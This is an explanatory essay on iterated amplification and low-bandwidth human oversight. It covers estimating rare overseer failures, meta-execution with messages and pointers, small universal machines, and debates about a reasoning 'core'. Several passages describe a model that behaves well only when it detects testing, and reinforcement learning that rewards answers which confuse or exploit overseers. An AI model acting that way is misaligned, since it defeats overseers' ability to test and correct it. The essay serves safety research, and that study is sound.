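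The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that extrapolated from the average query was too low in 72%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success, using 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risks in the rest.

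These methods extend what a limited number of tests can show, but only so far. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas 10⁸ and 10³⁰ are 22 orders of magnitude apart. They also assumed that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adjust to the model's answers. Adaptive attackers have defeated defences that passed fixed tests.

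A low-bandwidth overseer may also produce no near misses. A deterministic overseer either fails on a query or does not, so its elicitation probabilities are all zero or one. Testers would need some other measure of how close an answer came to failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses a risk score of this kind, and fine-tunes a model so that scores on a small set of tasks predict the worst case in a larger one. But a phrase like "not playing solitaire" might corrupt an overseer completely while every similar phrase has no effect, in which case the scores would give no warning.

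### Estimating rare failures directly

Testers can use importance sampling instead of extrapolating. They sample more heavily where failures are common, then weight the results to correct for this. If a tester produces a certain query 1,000 times as often as the original distribution does, each failure on that query counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Christiano's selective search lacks this correction. He guesses that selection would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often, but nobody knows the true factor for undiscovered attacks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that optimised searches in general show where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failures are. If the search finds nothing, the testers need to know how likely it was to find an attack if one existed. Kaur recommends measuring this on a model known to have the fault. To do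 the same with overseers, designers could secretly ask some of them to stop cooperating whenever they see a certain phrase, then count how often the testers discover this.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compared importance sampling with a method that does not need to find any failures. They used three small language models and picked outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They ran each model on about four billion random inputs to learn the true probabilities. They then tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the outputs even once.

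The alternative method records a model's internal state on each run and splits it into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the two varied independently, so 65,536 real states give about four billion artificial ones. The method estimates the probability of the rare output as the share of these artificial states that would produce it. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

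Wu and Hilton still thought this approach worth pursuing, because importance sampling works only if someone can find failures. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that can't feasibly be turned back into its input. Nobody could realistically find an input that produces a particular code, but it is easy to estimate the probability that an input will produce it by treating the codes as random. An attack on an overseer might be just as hard to find.

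More recently, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often finds no examples of the rarest outputs and therefore estimates their probability as zero. The method that recombines internal states avoids this but tends to overestimate the probability. Their new method searches through possible internal states in stages, moving closer to the rare output each time. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was more accurate on two of the three models and about equal on the other. If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, the recombination method's high estimates can be an advantage.

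In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until a rare output became common, then corrected for the change to estimate the output's original probability. They tested over 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on models with up to about 2.6 billion parameters. In their most easily checked experiments, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million.

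This work estimates failures that happen by chance on a fixed input, so it is less relevant to attacks, which depend on the choice of input. The researchers also have to specify the failure beforehand and give the method a signal that leads towards it. They can't do either for an unknown way of corrupting an overseer.

### Recognising an attack

All these calculations assume that testers notice a failure when it happens. In the forecasting experiments this was easy, because Jones and colleagues could look for a particular sentence or keyword, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. But a corrupted overseer may give an answer that looks normal.

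Suppose the testers notice only a fraction d of attacks. A clean run of n tests then limits the rate of noticeable attacks to 3/n and the rate of all attacks to 3/(dn). If the testers notice one attack in ten, 10⁸ tests give the same limit as 10⁷ tests in which every attack is noticed. If they never notice a certain kind of attack, no number of tests can limit its rate. A complete search of the inputs has the same weakness, because the testers would still approve bad answers they didn't recognize as bad.

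The unreasonably compelling arguments that Christiano worries about most are especially hard to catch, because they might convince the testers as well as the overseer. The testers would then record the overseer's agreement as good judgement. Short inputs reduce this danger, since few arguments fit into ten words, but they also make individual answers harder to judge. An overseer who replies "yes" to "is [a] safer than [b]?" may be honest, mistaken or malicious, and the testers can tell which only if they look up what [a] and [b] refer to.

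Overseers may also behave differently during a test. Kaur raises this problem for AI models that can tell when someone is evaluating them, but it applies to people too. Christiano suggested mixing tests freely with the collection of training data. If overseers cannot tell test queries from ordinary ones, they won't know when to be especially careful.

### From a tested overseer to a trained model

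The tests apply to the overseers, but people would use a model trained on the overseers' answers. A commenter on Saunders's post compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured creatures that passed on their genes, and it produced humans, who often want other things. Similarly, training on perfectly safe answers might produce a model that gives those answers in training for reasons that don't lead to safe answers elsewhere. Another commenter replies that Christiano expected IDA to help with much of this problem too, partly by making models easier to inspect.

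Sato's results show that GPT-5.2 could write code to simulate fluid flow but still got an entry wrong in the multiplication table up to 127 × 127, which is easy to write down and check. Nobody had trained it specifically to copy that table, so a dedicated model would probably do better. But even if a designer verified 10⁸ answers and trained a model on them, the model could still get some of them wrong.

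Good average performance in training gives little protection against attacks. If a model departs from its overseer on one training query in a million, a source of queries 20 bits (about a million times) more selective than the training data could, in the worst case, produce a departure every time. Many departures would be harmless slips, but the average score does not distinguish them from harmful ones.

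Designers would therefore want to test the model directly, but limiting what the overseer reads no longer helps much with this. Distillation trains the model to answer in one step a query that a group had to split up. The overseer may never have read more than ten words, but the model may have to process the whole document, and there are already 10³⁰ possible 38-word passages of typical English.

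A model might even look for signs that it is being tested and behave well only then. Wu and Hilton suggest testing such a model on a distribution wide enough to give every input it could receive in use at least a tiny probability, and then estimating how often it would do something catastrophic. The estimation method would have to work without any example of the catastrophic behaviour.

ARC is now trying to make such estimates from a model's weights. One of its researchers, speaking for himself, says the guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. His example is estimating whether more numbers below 2³⁰ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones. With ordinary sampling, they would assume the rest are similar and predict a 4% surplus of even cases across the whole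 range. With ARC's approach, they would assume the unchecked numbers split evenly and predict a total surplus of only 40. By the same rule, a long series of safe answers would not count as evidence about inputs that nobody has tried.

ARC has such an estimator for a simple type of neural network with random weights, and it is more efficient than sampling when averaged over many such networks. ARC's central conjecture is that an estimator at least as good as sampling exists for every type of network. Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into them that random networks lack, and the researcher says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs. The structure might be impossible to recover from the finished weights, so ARC plans to watch it form during training. For now, nobody can use this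 method to show that a model is as safe as the overseer it copies.

### Training that searches for weaknesses

The overseers' remaining weaknesses matter more in reinforcement learning than in imitation learning. A model trained only to imitate its overseers' answers gains nothing from finding inputs that confuse them. In reinforcement learning, the overseers score answers the model proposes, so training reinforces any answer that gets a high score, even one that does so by confusing them.

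If a system makes N independent attempts at an answer and keeps the one with the highest score, any particular answer can come up at most N times as often as it would in a single attempt. Selection therefore adds at most log₂N bits, or about 20 bits for a million attempts and 25 for 33 million. By the earlier bound, 10⁸ clean tests would guarantee nothing against the best of 33 million attempts, even if the attempts came from the same distribution as the tests. Reinforcement learning does not work exactly this way, because each adjustment builds on earlier ones, but it too can select very strongly over a long run.

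One possible defence is to have an amplified copy of an earlier model inspect the current one as it learns. If training changes the model gradually, the copy might catch an emerging trick before it becomes effective. But future training methods may take larger steps, and the copy would still have to recognise the trick, which is as hard for it as for the human testers.

Testing every input in a small set would stop reinforcement learning from finding an attack among those inputs, provided the testers judged every answer correctly. Training could still exploit the overseer's ordinary mistakes. Suppose an honest overseer scores short passages and gives slightly too many points to any that sound confident. Testers who look only for attacks will pass this overseer, since it is cooperating as well as it can. A model trained on its scores will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.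 To prevent this, the testers would have to check that each score is accurate as well as honest, and they may not know the right score for many of the 10⁸ inputs.

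## How workers who read only snippets can solve a large task

Knowing that a small set of inputs is safe is of little use unless overseers who read only those inputs can do large tasks. Splitting a task into parts is not enough to make this possible, but it does work in a simple case. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that designed ways of dividing thinking among many people, describes a worker (one copy of the overseer doing one small job) who is asked "What is 351 * 5019?" The worker asks others for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, gets back 1,505,700 and 250,950, and asks another to add these to 5,019. None of the workers has to do anything difficult to reach the answer, 1,761,669.

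This method works here because the whole question fits on one line. It fails on a task as simple as sorting a list of a million items, because the list is too long to give to the first worker. Adding workers doesn't help, since someone has to receive the whole list before anyone can divide it. Christiano's meta-execution avoids this problem by letting workers pass on data they have not read.

### Messages and pointers

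The basic unit of meta-execution is the message, a short text that may contain pointers to other messages or to other workers. If someone writes the multiplication question as "What is [300] * [5019]?", the brackets turn the two numbers into separate messages, and the next worker sees only "What is #1 * #2?" That worker can open either number to read it, or pass it on unopened in another question, such as "Is #1 equal to 1?"

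Workers can represent a large object as a tree of small messages. A book, for example, can be a message that contains its first sentence and a pointer to the rest. That pointer leads to a message with the second sentence and another pointer, and so on. Anyone who has a pointer to the first message can forward the whole book in a few words.

At any moment a worker can do one of four things:

- open a pointer and read the message behind it;
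- create a new worker and get a pointer to it;
- send a message to a worker and see the reply;
- reply to whoever asked the question, which ends the job.

Pointers are enough for a worker to handle things it never sees. In one of Christiano's examples, a worker has to find the smallest item in a list. It has pointers to the first item, to the remaining items, and to another worker who can say which of two items is smaller. The first worker can organise all the comparisons without knowing whether the items are numbers, countries or dogs.

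Nobody can change a message once it exists. A worker asked to "sort the list [purple]" replies that the sorted version is [black], and [purple] still refers to the unsorted list. The system preserves workers in the same way. After a worker answers a question, others can consult either the version that has seen the question or the version that hasn't. People can't return to an earlier state of mind, so in trials with people Ought would use a different person each time and show them a record of what the earlier worker saw.

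Christiano uses this rule because a worker who could alter shared data would need to know who else was using it and what they expected to find there. A worker who sees only ten words could hardly know that. With fixed messages, the worker only has to decide which reply would most help the asker.

The process starts with a single question, roughly "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" [red] stands for everything the system remembers, and [blue] for whatever has just arrived, such as the tenant's lease. The answer may be long too, and no worker needs to read it. A program splits the question into one about the answer's first character and one about the rest. It replaces the question about a character with one about the character's numerical code, and finds that number through questions about whether it is zero and then whether it is even. This reduces everything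 to yes-or-no questions, and the program can repeat a question if it gets any other reply.

Christiano also gives the first worker a budget, for example 10⁹ operations. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one operation. Workers hand over part of their budget with every question and get back what the recipient did not use. A worker who runs out has to reply immediately, though the reply can be a request for more operations.

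### Adding two 1,000-digit numbers

Suppose the system has to add two numbers of 1,000 digits each. Each number is a message of the form "last digit 7, earlier digits [p]", where [p] leads to another message of the same form. The first worker receives the request "add [x] and [y], carrying 0" and takes these steps:

1. Open [x], and find the last digit 7 and a pointer [p] to the earlier digits.
2. Open [y], and find the last digit 8 and a pointer [q].
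3. Work out that 7 + 8 + 0 = 15, so the digit to write is 5 and the carry is 1.
4. Ask another worker to "add [p] and [q], carrying 1", and get back a pointer [r] to the result.
5. Reply "last digit 5, earlier digits [r]".

The second worker does the same with the next digit of each number. If these are 4 and 5, the sum with the carry is 10, so the worker writes 0 and passes on a carry of 1. After 1,000 steps, the next worker finds no digits left in either number. It writes a final 1 if there is a carry, and otherwise nothing.

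Only the two digits and the carry differ from one digit step to the next. They have 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations, so the workers need only a table with 200 entries, plus two for the end of the numbers. The pointers add no entries if every worker sees them as #1, #2 and so on. The same table works whether the numbers have four digits or a million, as long as both are the same length. Each step takes three operations (opening two pointers and sending one question), so a sum with about 1,000 steps takes about 3,000 operations.

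Pointers also let workers pass on numbers without reading all their digits. When adding two 1,000-digit numbers, the first worker reads two digits and forwards the other 1,998 unread. It then returns a sum of up to 1,001 digits after reading only one of them. Without pointers, its input would be all 2,000 digits, which have 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible values. A limit of 10⁸ possible inputs would allow only two four-digit numbers. An outside program could replace the pointers by giving workers one pair of digits at a time, but only because its designers knew beforehand what order to read them in.

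### A sentence that nobody reads whole

People have known how to do long addition for centuries, but there is no comparable procedure for understanding a sentence. In his defence against the magic phrase, Christiano sketches what such a procedure might produce. For a sentence saying that somebody is not doing something, the top message would be "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]". Opening [y] would show "does not satisfy the property [z]", and opening [z] would show "is currently performing action [w]". A worker who opens only one of these messages learns little about the sentence.

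A forum discussion of the proposal contains a fuller account of how workers might get from the words to such a structure. One participant asked for a worked example and supplied a deliberately tricky sentence of 20 words about some restless schoolchildren. In the reply, the first worker receives a pointer to the list of words and considers every way of cutting the list in two. For each cut it asks other workers:

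1. What are the most plausible meanings of the first part, and how plausible is each?
2. What are the most plausible meanings of the second part, and how plausible is each?
3. For each pair of these meanings, what could the two parts mean together, and how plausible is that?

One cut splits a sentence after the words "Some of the undisciplined children in his class". This first part is described roughly as "a noun phrase that refers to [y] and implies [x]". The second part, which says that they couldn't sit still for long, is described as a verb phrase whose subject satisfies [w]. Another worker can combine the two descriptions into "[x] is true, and [y] satisfies [w]" without knowing that the sentence is about children.

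Other workers judge whether anyone is likely to mean that. They ask what would follow if it were true, whether the speaker could have said it another way, and how often people want to say such things. They might also look up how common a construction is in a large collection of text.

The sentence was tricky because it has a second meaning, that the undisciplined children *tended* not to be able to sit still. The person who wrote the reply wasn't sure that the workers would find this meaning. They might need a very large search for similar uses, or a deliberate search through meanings close to the obvious one. This makes the example weaker evidence than the addition. Anyone can check that the 200 entries give the right sum, but the procedure for the sentence is only an outline, written by someone who already understood it and knew which way of splitting it up was worth pursuing.

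### How the answer tree grows

The same reply contains the concession that working out the whole tree would be "exponentially slow". Suppose the workers split every phrase in two in every possible way until only single words remain, and keep no record of earlier answers. A single word takes one question. A two-word phrase takes three, one for the phrase and one for each word. A three-word phrase takes nine, and each further word triples the number. A 20-word sentence would take 3¹⁹ questions, or about 1.16 billion, which is more than Christiano's example budget of 10⁹ operations.

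Nearly all of these questions are repeats. A 20-word sentence contains only 210 phrases (runs of consecutive words), and there are 1,330 ways to cut one of these phrases in two. If the system stores every answer and reuses it when the phrase recurs, the workers have 210 phrases to interpret and 1,330 cuts to consider. They also need to discard unlikely meanings early, because otherwise the number of meanings multiplies at every level. If they keep five for each phrase, there are 25 pairs to check at every cut, or about 33,000 in total.

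Ought explains that pointers make stored answers more useful. A worker who has not opened a pointer would have done the same thing whatever was behind it, so the system can reuse that worker's decision for any content. For example, a worker given the question "What is the length of list #1?" asks whether the list is empty. If it is, the answer is 0. If not, the worker asks for the length of the list without its first item and adds 1. Once the system has recorded these two cases, it can measure lists of any length without consulting the overseer about the procedure again.

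The table of answers can therefore stay the same size as the task grows. The number of questions still grows, at a rate that depends on how the parts of the task affect one another.

| What the workers have to do | Questions for 1,000 pieces | Questions for 2,000 pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look at each piece and combine the results in pairs | 1,999 | 3,999 |
| Compare every piece with every other | about 500,000 | about 2 million |
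| Try every possible selection of pieces | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10⁶⁰² |

Finding the clause about pets in a lease is a task of the first kind, and checking whether any two clauses contradict each other is a task of the second. Picking the best combination of projects for a city budget may be a task of the third kind if there is no shortcut, and then no number of workers is enough. A single clever reader couldn't solve it without a shortcut either, but might see one that nobody can see from one piece.

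The depth of the tree also matters. In the addition example, each worker waits for the next, so the chain is 1,000 workers long. In the idealised training cycle, where every round adds one level of delegation, this chain would take about 1,000 rounds, and real distillation loses something in each. The workers can make the tree shallower by splitting the digits of both numbers into upper and lower halves. They add the upper halves twice, once assuming a carry from below and once assuming none, and keep the result that matches the actual carry. If they keep splitting the halves in the same way, down to single digits, the tree is only about ten levels deep and takes at most about 4,000 questions.

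### A table of 28 entries that can run any program

The addition table can only add, but an even smaller table can carry out every computation that any computer can. The proof uses the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a long tape divided into cells, each containing one symbol. The machine reads one cell at a time and is always in one of a few internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule specifies what to write in the cell, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can do the work of any other Turing machine if given a description of it on the tape.

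*The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) surveys the smallest machines of this kind. In 1962, Marvin Minsky found one with seven states and four symbols, so its table has at most 7 × 4 = 28 entries.

Ought uses universal machines to show that delegation with pointers can compute anything computable. Each worker carries out one step and needs to see only the current place on the machine's tape. Suppose a worker receives "state 3, symbol 2, left [l], right [r]", and the rule for this case is to write 1, move right and enter state 5. The worker opens [r] and finds the symbol 0 and a pointer [s] to everything beyond it. The worker then passes on "state 5, symbol 0, left [m], right [s]", where [m] is a new message containing the symbol 1 and the pointer [l]. However long the tape is, a worker faces at most 28 situations, and a tester could check them all in 14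 minutes at 30 seconds each.

Tables can be even smaller if the tape may start with a repeating pattern instead of blanks. Neary and Woods found a machine with 17 rules that is universal when one side of its tape contains endless copies of a fixed word. It needs fewer rules partly because a machine that marks symbols while reading its program normally has to restore them afterwards, whereas this kind can move on to a fresh copy.

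Rule 110 can carry out any computation using only eight entries, if the starting row is chosen suitably and has a repeating pattern on both sides. Each cell in the row contains 0 or 1. All the cells change at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so there is one entry for each of the eight possible combinations. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, except when all three cells are 1, and otherwise it becomes 0.

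For about forty years, the best known methods for running programs on the machines with the smallest tables took an enormous number of steps, because they wrote the contents of the tape in unary, where the number 1,000 is a row of a thousand marks. A 1,000-digit number written that way would not fit in the universe. *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines* proved that these machines can work much faster. If the original program takes *t* steps, the small machine takes at most on the order of t⁸(log t)⁴. Neary and Woods report a later improvement to t⁴(log t)², and some slightly larger machines need only about t².

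For a program of 1,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, these last two figures are about 100 trillion steps and one million. The number of steps no longer grows exponentially, but it is still far larger than the 1,000 digit steps of a table made for addition. A practical system would need workers who can do more in one step than a 28-entry table allows.

### Knowing which computation to run

The universal machine shows that workers who read only snippets can in principle reach any computable answer, provided they have enough time and the stored messages stay intact. But somebody has to write the program on the tape, and the 28 rules don't help with that.

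One of Ought's sample tasks is "Tell me how to invest $100k to achieve the most social good." Any computer could do the arithmetic in a good answer, but it is hard to work out which arithmetic to do. Someone has to decide what should count as social good, whose estimates to trust and when to stop looking, and no existing program does this reliably. With long addition, the designers could make all such decisions before the first worker started.

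The tiny table also makes the workers safe, but that safety is nearly worthless. A tester can confirm that all 28 entries are right, yet the workers will run a program that recommends a swindler as accurately as one that recommends a sensible charity. The danger now lies in the program, which nobody has tested. To gain any benefit from human overseers, the designers need inputs large enough for human judgement to affect what happens next, as when a worker reads "no pets" and knows that this includes dogs.

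Wei Dai questioned whether there is a useful middle ground. He argued that if the inputs are so small that workers cannot use their native understanding of people, the workers become "human transistors" following somebody else's algorithm, and the designers might as well run the algorithm on a computer. Another participant in the discussion replied that iterated amplification would still have two advantages. It could train a fast model to give the same answers as a good algorithm that takes far too long, and people who read only small inputs can still express much more than anyone could program by hand. The participant thought the first advantage more important. However, it helps only once somebody has an algorithm that works, and only the second could help the workers find one.

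Meta-execution splits up decisions as well as data, which in one respect makes it harder to find a way to break a task down. In ordinary delegation, a worker reads a question and decides what to ask next. In meta-execution, as Ought describes it, a group of workers makes that decision by answering the question "What action should we take in context #1?" The context is a tree that goes down to single letters. This protects workers from contexts that would corrupt someone who read them directly. But nobody sees the whole situation when making the decision, and each decision may need its own tree.

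Ought adds that when a large tree goes wrong even though every worker acts sensibly, nobody is in a position to notice. Ought proposes a command that gives a worker a pointer to the record of the entire computation. Other workers can then investigate the record, for example by asking whether any part of it searched through more than a million options. But the record is huge, so they have to study it in snippets too, which may be as hard as the original task. Ought suspects a bootstrapping problem. Workers who could already reason well about large computations could repair their methods, but they may need better methods before they can reason that well.

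### Christiano's change of mind

In 2016 Christiano thought meta-execution might be enough to protect sophisticated AI systems from attacks. In a later note, he wrote that it "can't work" on its own, without saying why.

His later *Universality and security amplification* does not explicitly supply one either, but in it meta-execution covers only one of the five things the defence needs, the procedure for breaking queries down. The other four, including a better measure of complexity and an argument that corrigible members make a corrigible group, were unfinished. If "on its own" refers to this, the note is a modest correction.

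A more damaging possibility is that people can use some abilities only on a whole text, as they seem to do in translation. No refinement of messages and pointers would recover such an ability, and if the workers needed one to stay cooperative, meta-execution would fail as a defence too.

An outside reader asked on the forum why hardly anyone discussed security amplification or meta-execution any more, having found only one passing mention of either in three years. The only reply, offered as a personal impression, was that a bureaucracy of many well-behaved agents wouldn't necessarily behave well.

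## Whether a small set of questions can support general reasoning

Christiano proposed to keep splitting tasks even where people do them worse in pieces, and accept that the group loses some abilities as a result. The person answering queries becomes what he calls an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion or so most common queries. The proposal works only if this overseer is still universal, meaning that enough copies of the overseer, organised through meta-execution, could become arbitrarily capable. If the group stops improving no matter how many copies join, the limit on reading has taken away too much ability.

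The questions that a universal but impoverished overseer can answer form a core for reasoning. People could write down the answers once, and using that list repeatedly would produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour.

A core is useful only if it is small enough to record and test. Christiano notes that if people are universal at all, some core trivially exists, because the set of all questions a person can put into words in a lifetime would be one. Nobody could record or test that core, since by Saunders's conversion there are roughly 10⁸⁰ passages of typical English just 100 words long. Answering a billion questions at 30 seconds each would take about 5,000 person-years, or five years for a thousand people.

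To reason generally, the overseers have to find out for themselves what to compute. A table of 28 entries is enough to run any program, but only if someone else supplies the program. If a table had entries only for doing arithmetic and looking up facts, a larger group using it could do more sums and look up more facts, but it would never get better at choosing which ones. If the table also had entries for questions like "what would make method [m] give a wrong answer?" and "did [m] work on cases like [x]?", its users could test their methods and replace the bad ones, perhaps including the methods they use for testing. The open question is whether a billion entries would let them keep improving their methods without limit.

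Christiano uses "arbitrarily capable" in a restricted sense, since he accepts that the group will lack some knowledge and need outside help. The core needn't contain the safe dose of a drug, for example, but its users must be able to work out whom to ask and how much to trust the answer. Trusting outsiders carries its own risks, so he thinks this separates the problem from training the agent but doesn't remove it.

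In the discussion that followed Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano said he wanted a core to have two properties. As the group grows, it must not begin to optimise in ways that take control away from the user. It must also become more competent, including at modelling the user, detecting ambiguity, and deciding when to ask for more information. He was not optimistic about finding a core that is already very good at these things, so he was looking for one that could become so. He added that even with such a core, important questions would remain, such as whether people's values might drift during long deliberation.

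### Replacing the person with a lookup table

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* argues that a lookup table of a person's recorded responses, including any subqueries, could replace a low-bandwidth overseer, because the set of permitted inputs is finite. It therefore argues against relying on such an overseer to notice when something looks wrong, as a sensible person would.

A tree of lookup tables can therefore do anything that a tree of low-bandwidth overseers can. Any reason to doubt that the lookup tables could plan a city district applies equally to the overseers.

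The argument assumes that the person's response depends only on the current input, which complete testing already requires. If the person varies the wording at random, the table can store each possible wording and its probability.

The group could still be intelligent despite this equivalence, because the recorded answers contain human judgement. But every useful reaction has to be in the table before the system starts. A person who reads a whole lease may realise that the tenant is really asking how to avoid eviction, whereas a tree of tables will reach that conclusion only if some entry contains the question of why she wants to know.

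Saunders concludes that low-bandwidth oversight requires designers to solve several hard problems before they can use IDA. They must know how to split tasks capably and corrigibly, and they need a more exact definition of "corrigible" to judge whether they have succeeded. They also need to understand how people settle philosophical questions, in enough detail to reproduce the process with lookup tables.

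Saunders compares this last requirement to MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design (also called agent foundations), a search for a mathematical account of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. The tables would have to implement an algorithm, possibly far too slow to run directly, that produces the results MIRI is seeking. For decision theory, these would include criteria for a good theory, a range of candidate theories, and an initial probability for each. In favour of this route, Saunders suggests that an algorithm for finding the right decision theory might be easier to define than the theory itself.

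With high-bandwidth overseers, designers could leave part of this work until the system is running. Assistants could summarise the considerations in a difficult decision, and a competent person could often decide well without an explicit theory of decisions. After working through the difference between low- and high-bandwidth oversight, Saunders was more nervous about whether Christiano's approach would succeed.

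### The overseer's manual

Saunders has also contrasted three ways to picture the person inside HCH. In the most familiar one, a man named Bob takes a job on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. He receives questions in ordinary language, thinks briefly, asks other workers for help and combines their answers. Bob's good intentions, human way of thinking and readable messages may be reasons to trust this arrangement, but Saunders considers them an incomplete case for safety, because a large group of Bobs could still hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident.

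In his second picture, Alice leads a team of safety researchers and there is no Bob. The team writes a list of 100 million queries that they claim cover all human reasoning. For each query, they write the subqueries to ask and some simple code to combine the answers. The case for safety depends on what the team knows about AI safety, what it can prove about the system, and how the system performs in demonstrations.

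In the third picture, Alice's team writes an overseer's manual with instructions for splitting questions corrigibly. Bob studies and applies the instructions while the team monitors his work. The researchers have already run many experiments with people like Bob, so they know what kinds of answers he will give. Bob stands in for a lookup table that is too large to write down. Saunders compares him to a translator. Listing a German version of every ten-word English sentence would take too long, but people can learn to translate any of them.

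The practical arrangement depends on the number of permitted inputs. Designers could build a table for 10⁸ inputs. For 10¹² inputs, recording the answers would take about five million person-years, so they would need Bob and the manual. They also couldn't check Bob's response to every input, so they would have to rely on samples and on their understanding of how people use the manual.

A lookup table and a manual also differ in how they handle mistakes. If a question contains a typing error, Bob can probably see what the writer meant, but the table has no entry for it unless the team added one. A participant in the discussion of Saunders's account suggested that a program could add misspelt versions of every question automatically, and that the team could write a thousand checks to flag signs of trouble, but conceded that finding a way to correct every kind of mistake might take a lot of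 resources.

The same participant acknowledged that Bob's advantage shrinks when he sees only a few words. If "is a cat a pet?" reaches him as "is a car a pet?", he has no context that would let him notice the error, and both he and the table will answer "no".

Another reader worried that errors would build up as in a game of telephone, because each worker understands words slightly differently. A manual can reduce this with definitions and examples. The team that writes a lookup table can agree on meanings among themselves.

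### People as transistors

Both the table and the manual shift most of the difficult thinking to Alice's team, and Wei Dai pointed out that this gives up an advantage Daniel Dewey had seen in learning to reason from people. Dewey had argued that this approach should cope better with unforeseen problems than a formal theory. People would bring their whole way of reasoning with them, so researchers wouldn't have to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning beforehand. Wei Dai asked whether a lookup table would put researchers back to doing that. Saunders had reached a similar view in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. In the low-bandwidth version, people first work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI then learns from that reasoning.

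Saunders suggested that overseers' ability to notice an ambiguity in a request shouldn't be judged by what one person could do in 15 minutes, because AI researchers could spend a long time preparing the overseers, who would also have many assistants. Wei Dai, who had remarked that overseers would become "human transistors", replied that he found it hard to imagine any training that would let people detect ambiguities from tiny inputs without amounting to "execute this hand-coded algorithm".

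Christiano agreed that a small core could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors. He did not share the intuition that researchers would have to write a corrigible, universal core by hand, and he thought working on the problem would settle that question better than comparing intuitions.

Speed and expressive power, the two advantages mentioned in reply to the transistor objection, apply in different situations. Speed matters even if the objection is right and the overseers only follow an algorithm. If a procedure answers each question by consulting two copies of itself, through 30 levels, a single answer takes about a billion calls. Amplification could instead train a model over 30 rounds. If each round uses a million training answers, and each answer takes one call to the procedure and two to the current model, training takes 90 million calls. The finished model can then answer in one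 call, if distillation loses little.

Wei Dai objected that people would then be unnecessary, since the algorithm could serve as the first overseer. He also asked why IDA should be the best way to approximate the algorithm, as many difficult algorithms have faster, specially designed approximations. Christiano accepted the first point and said he would be happy to replace IDA if someone found another suitable method. But the result has to compete with deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks learn by trial and error, so the approximation has to draw on the same learning power. He knew of no other proposal that would do this and doubted that the form of the algorithm would suggest one.

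Expressive power matters if people still contribute something that programmers couldn't write. If each of 10⁸ answers selects one of about a thousand reasonable responses, the full table contains about a billion bits of human choices. People can make many of these choices without being able to state a rule, such as when they recognise "can you open a window?" as a request. But people who read only snippets still couldn't use unspoken knowledge that depends on seeing more of the task.

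Speed alone doesn't restore the benefit Dewey described, because a fast copy of a flawed algorithm has the same flaws. If researchers have overlooked a critical problem of reasoning, only the judgement in the human answers could make up for it.

### An explicit core or a messy one

Christiano estimated that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core that people understand and a 50% chance of a messy core learned from humans. These figures are conditional on amplification working well, so they don't measure how likely it is to do so.

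An explicit core would make amplification much easier to analyse and might make the resulting system much easier to verify. With a messy core, researchers might know each answer but not why the answers together produce good reasoning.

Wei Dai feared that a group that learned its methods from people might do well at first but run into trouble later. It might begin with improvised ways of representing what a user values. At some point it should ask whether it can trust them, and it would need a better theory to find out. People may be able to develop such theories without being able to explain how. If the core lacks this ability, the group's methods may improve too slowly or even get worse.

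Christiano replied that people also start with informal ideas about value and expect to make them more exact over time, and he saw no sharp change between the short run and the long run. He also didn't require IDA to solve the long-run problem, since the system could admit ignorance or delegate the question to a different process. Wei Dai answered that the system would still need enough philosophical competence to recognise when to do so. Christiano agreed that recognising one's own mistakes may be hard, but he saw no reason to expect a simple, systematic error such as overconfidence.

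Their disagreement explains why Christiano's search for a core overlaps with agent foundations. He thought research like MIRI's, if it adds value, would most likely do so by finding an explicit core that amplification could then turn into a competitive AI. He did not expect this research to produce an explicit recipe for building a general intelligence.

Christiano wanted a different kind of result from the ones MIRI was pursuing. A core would look more like a solution to metaphilosophy, the study of how people answer philosophical questions. It probably wouldn't contain the right decision theory, but the group would use it to work out questions like that later. He therefore thought most of MIRI's past and current work was a poor way to approach the problem. He said that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate had explicitly rejected his position because they had a different view of how one would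 approximate an idealised algorithm.

Wei Dai had made similar criticisms of MIRI but was more sympathetic to its priorities. MIRI then hoped to build an AI for limited tasks, use it to stabilise the world, and solve the remaining problems without time pressure, so metaphilosophy could wait. Dai thought this plan was very unlikely to succeed, but he thought the same of other approaches and preferred that people pursue several in parallel.

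A core that is a table would also be much longer than a formal theory. One participant in the discussion of the overseer's manual saw this as an advantage, because designers can make a table more robust by adding more answers that humans have reasoned out. The participant therefore thought the problem could be easier than MIRI's, though still hard to get right.

### Whether many weak reasoners make a strong one

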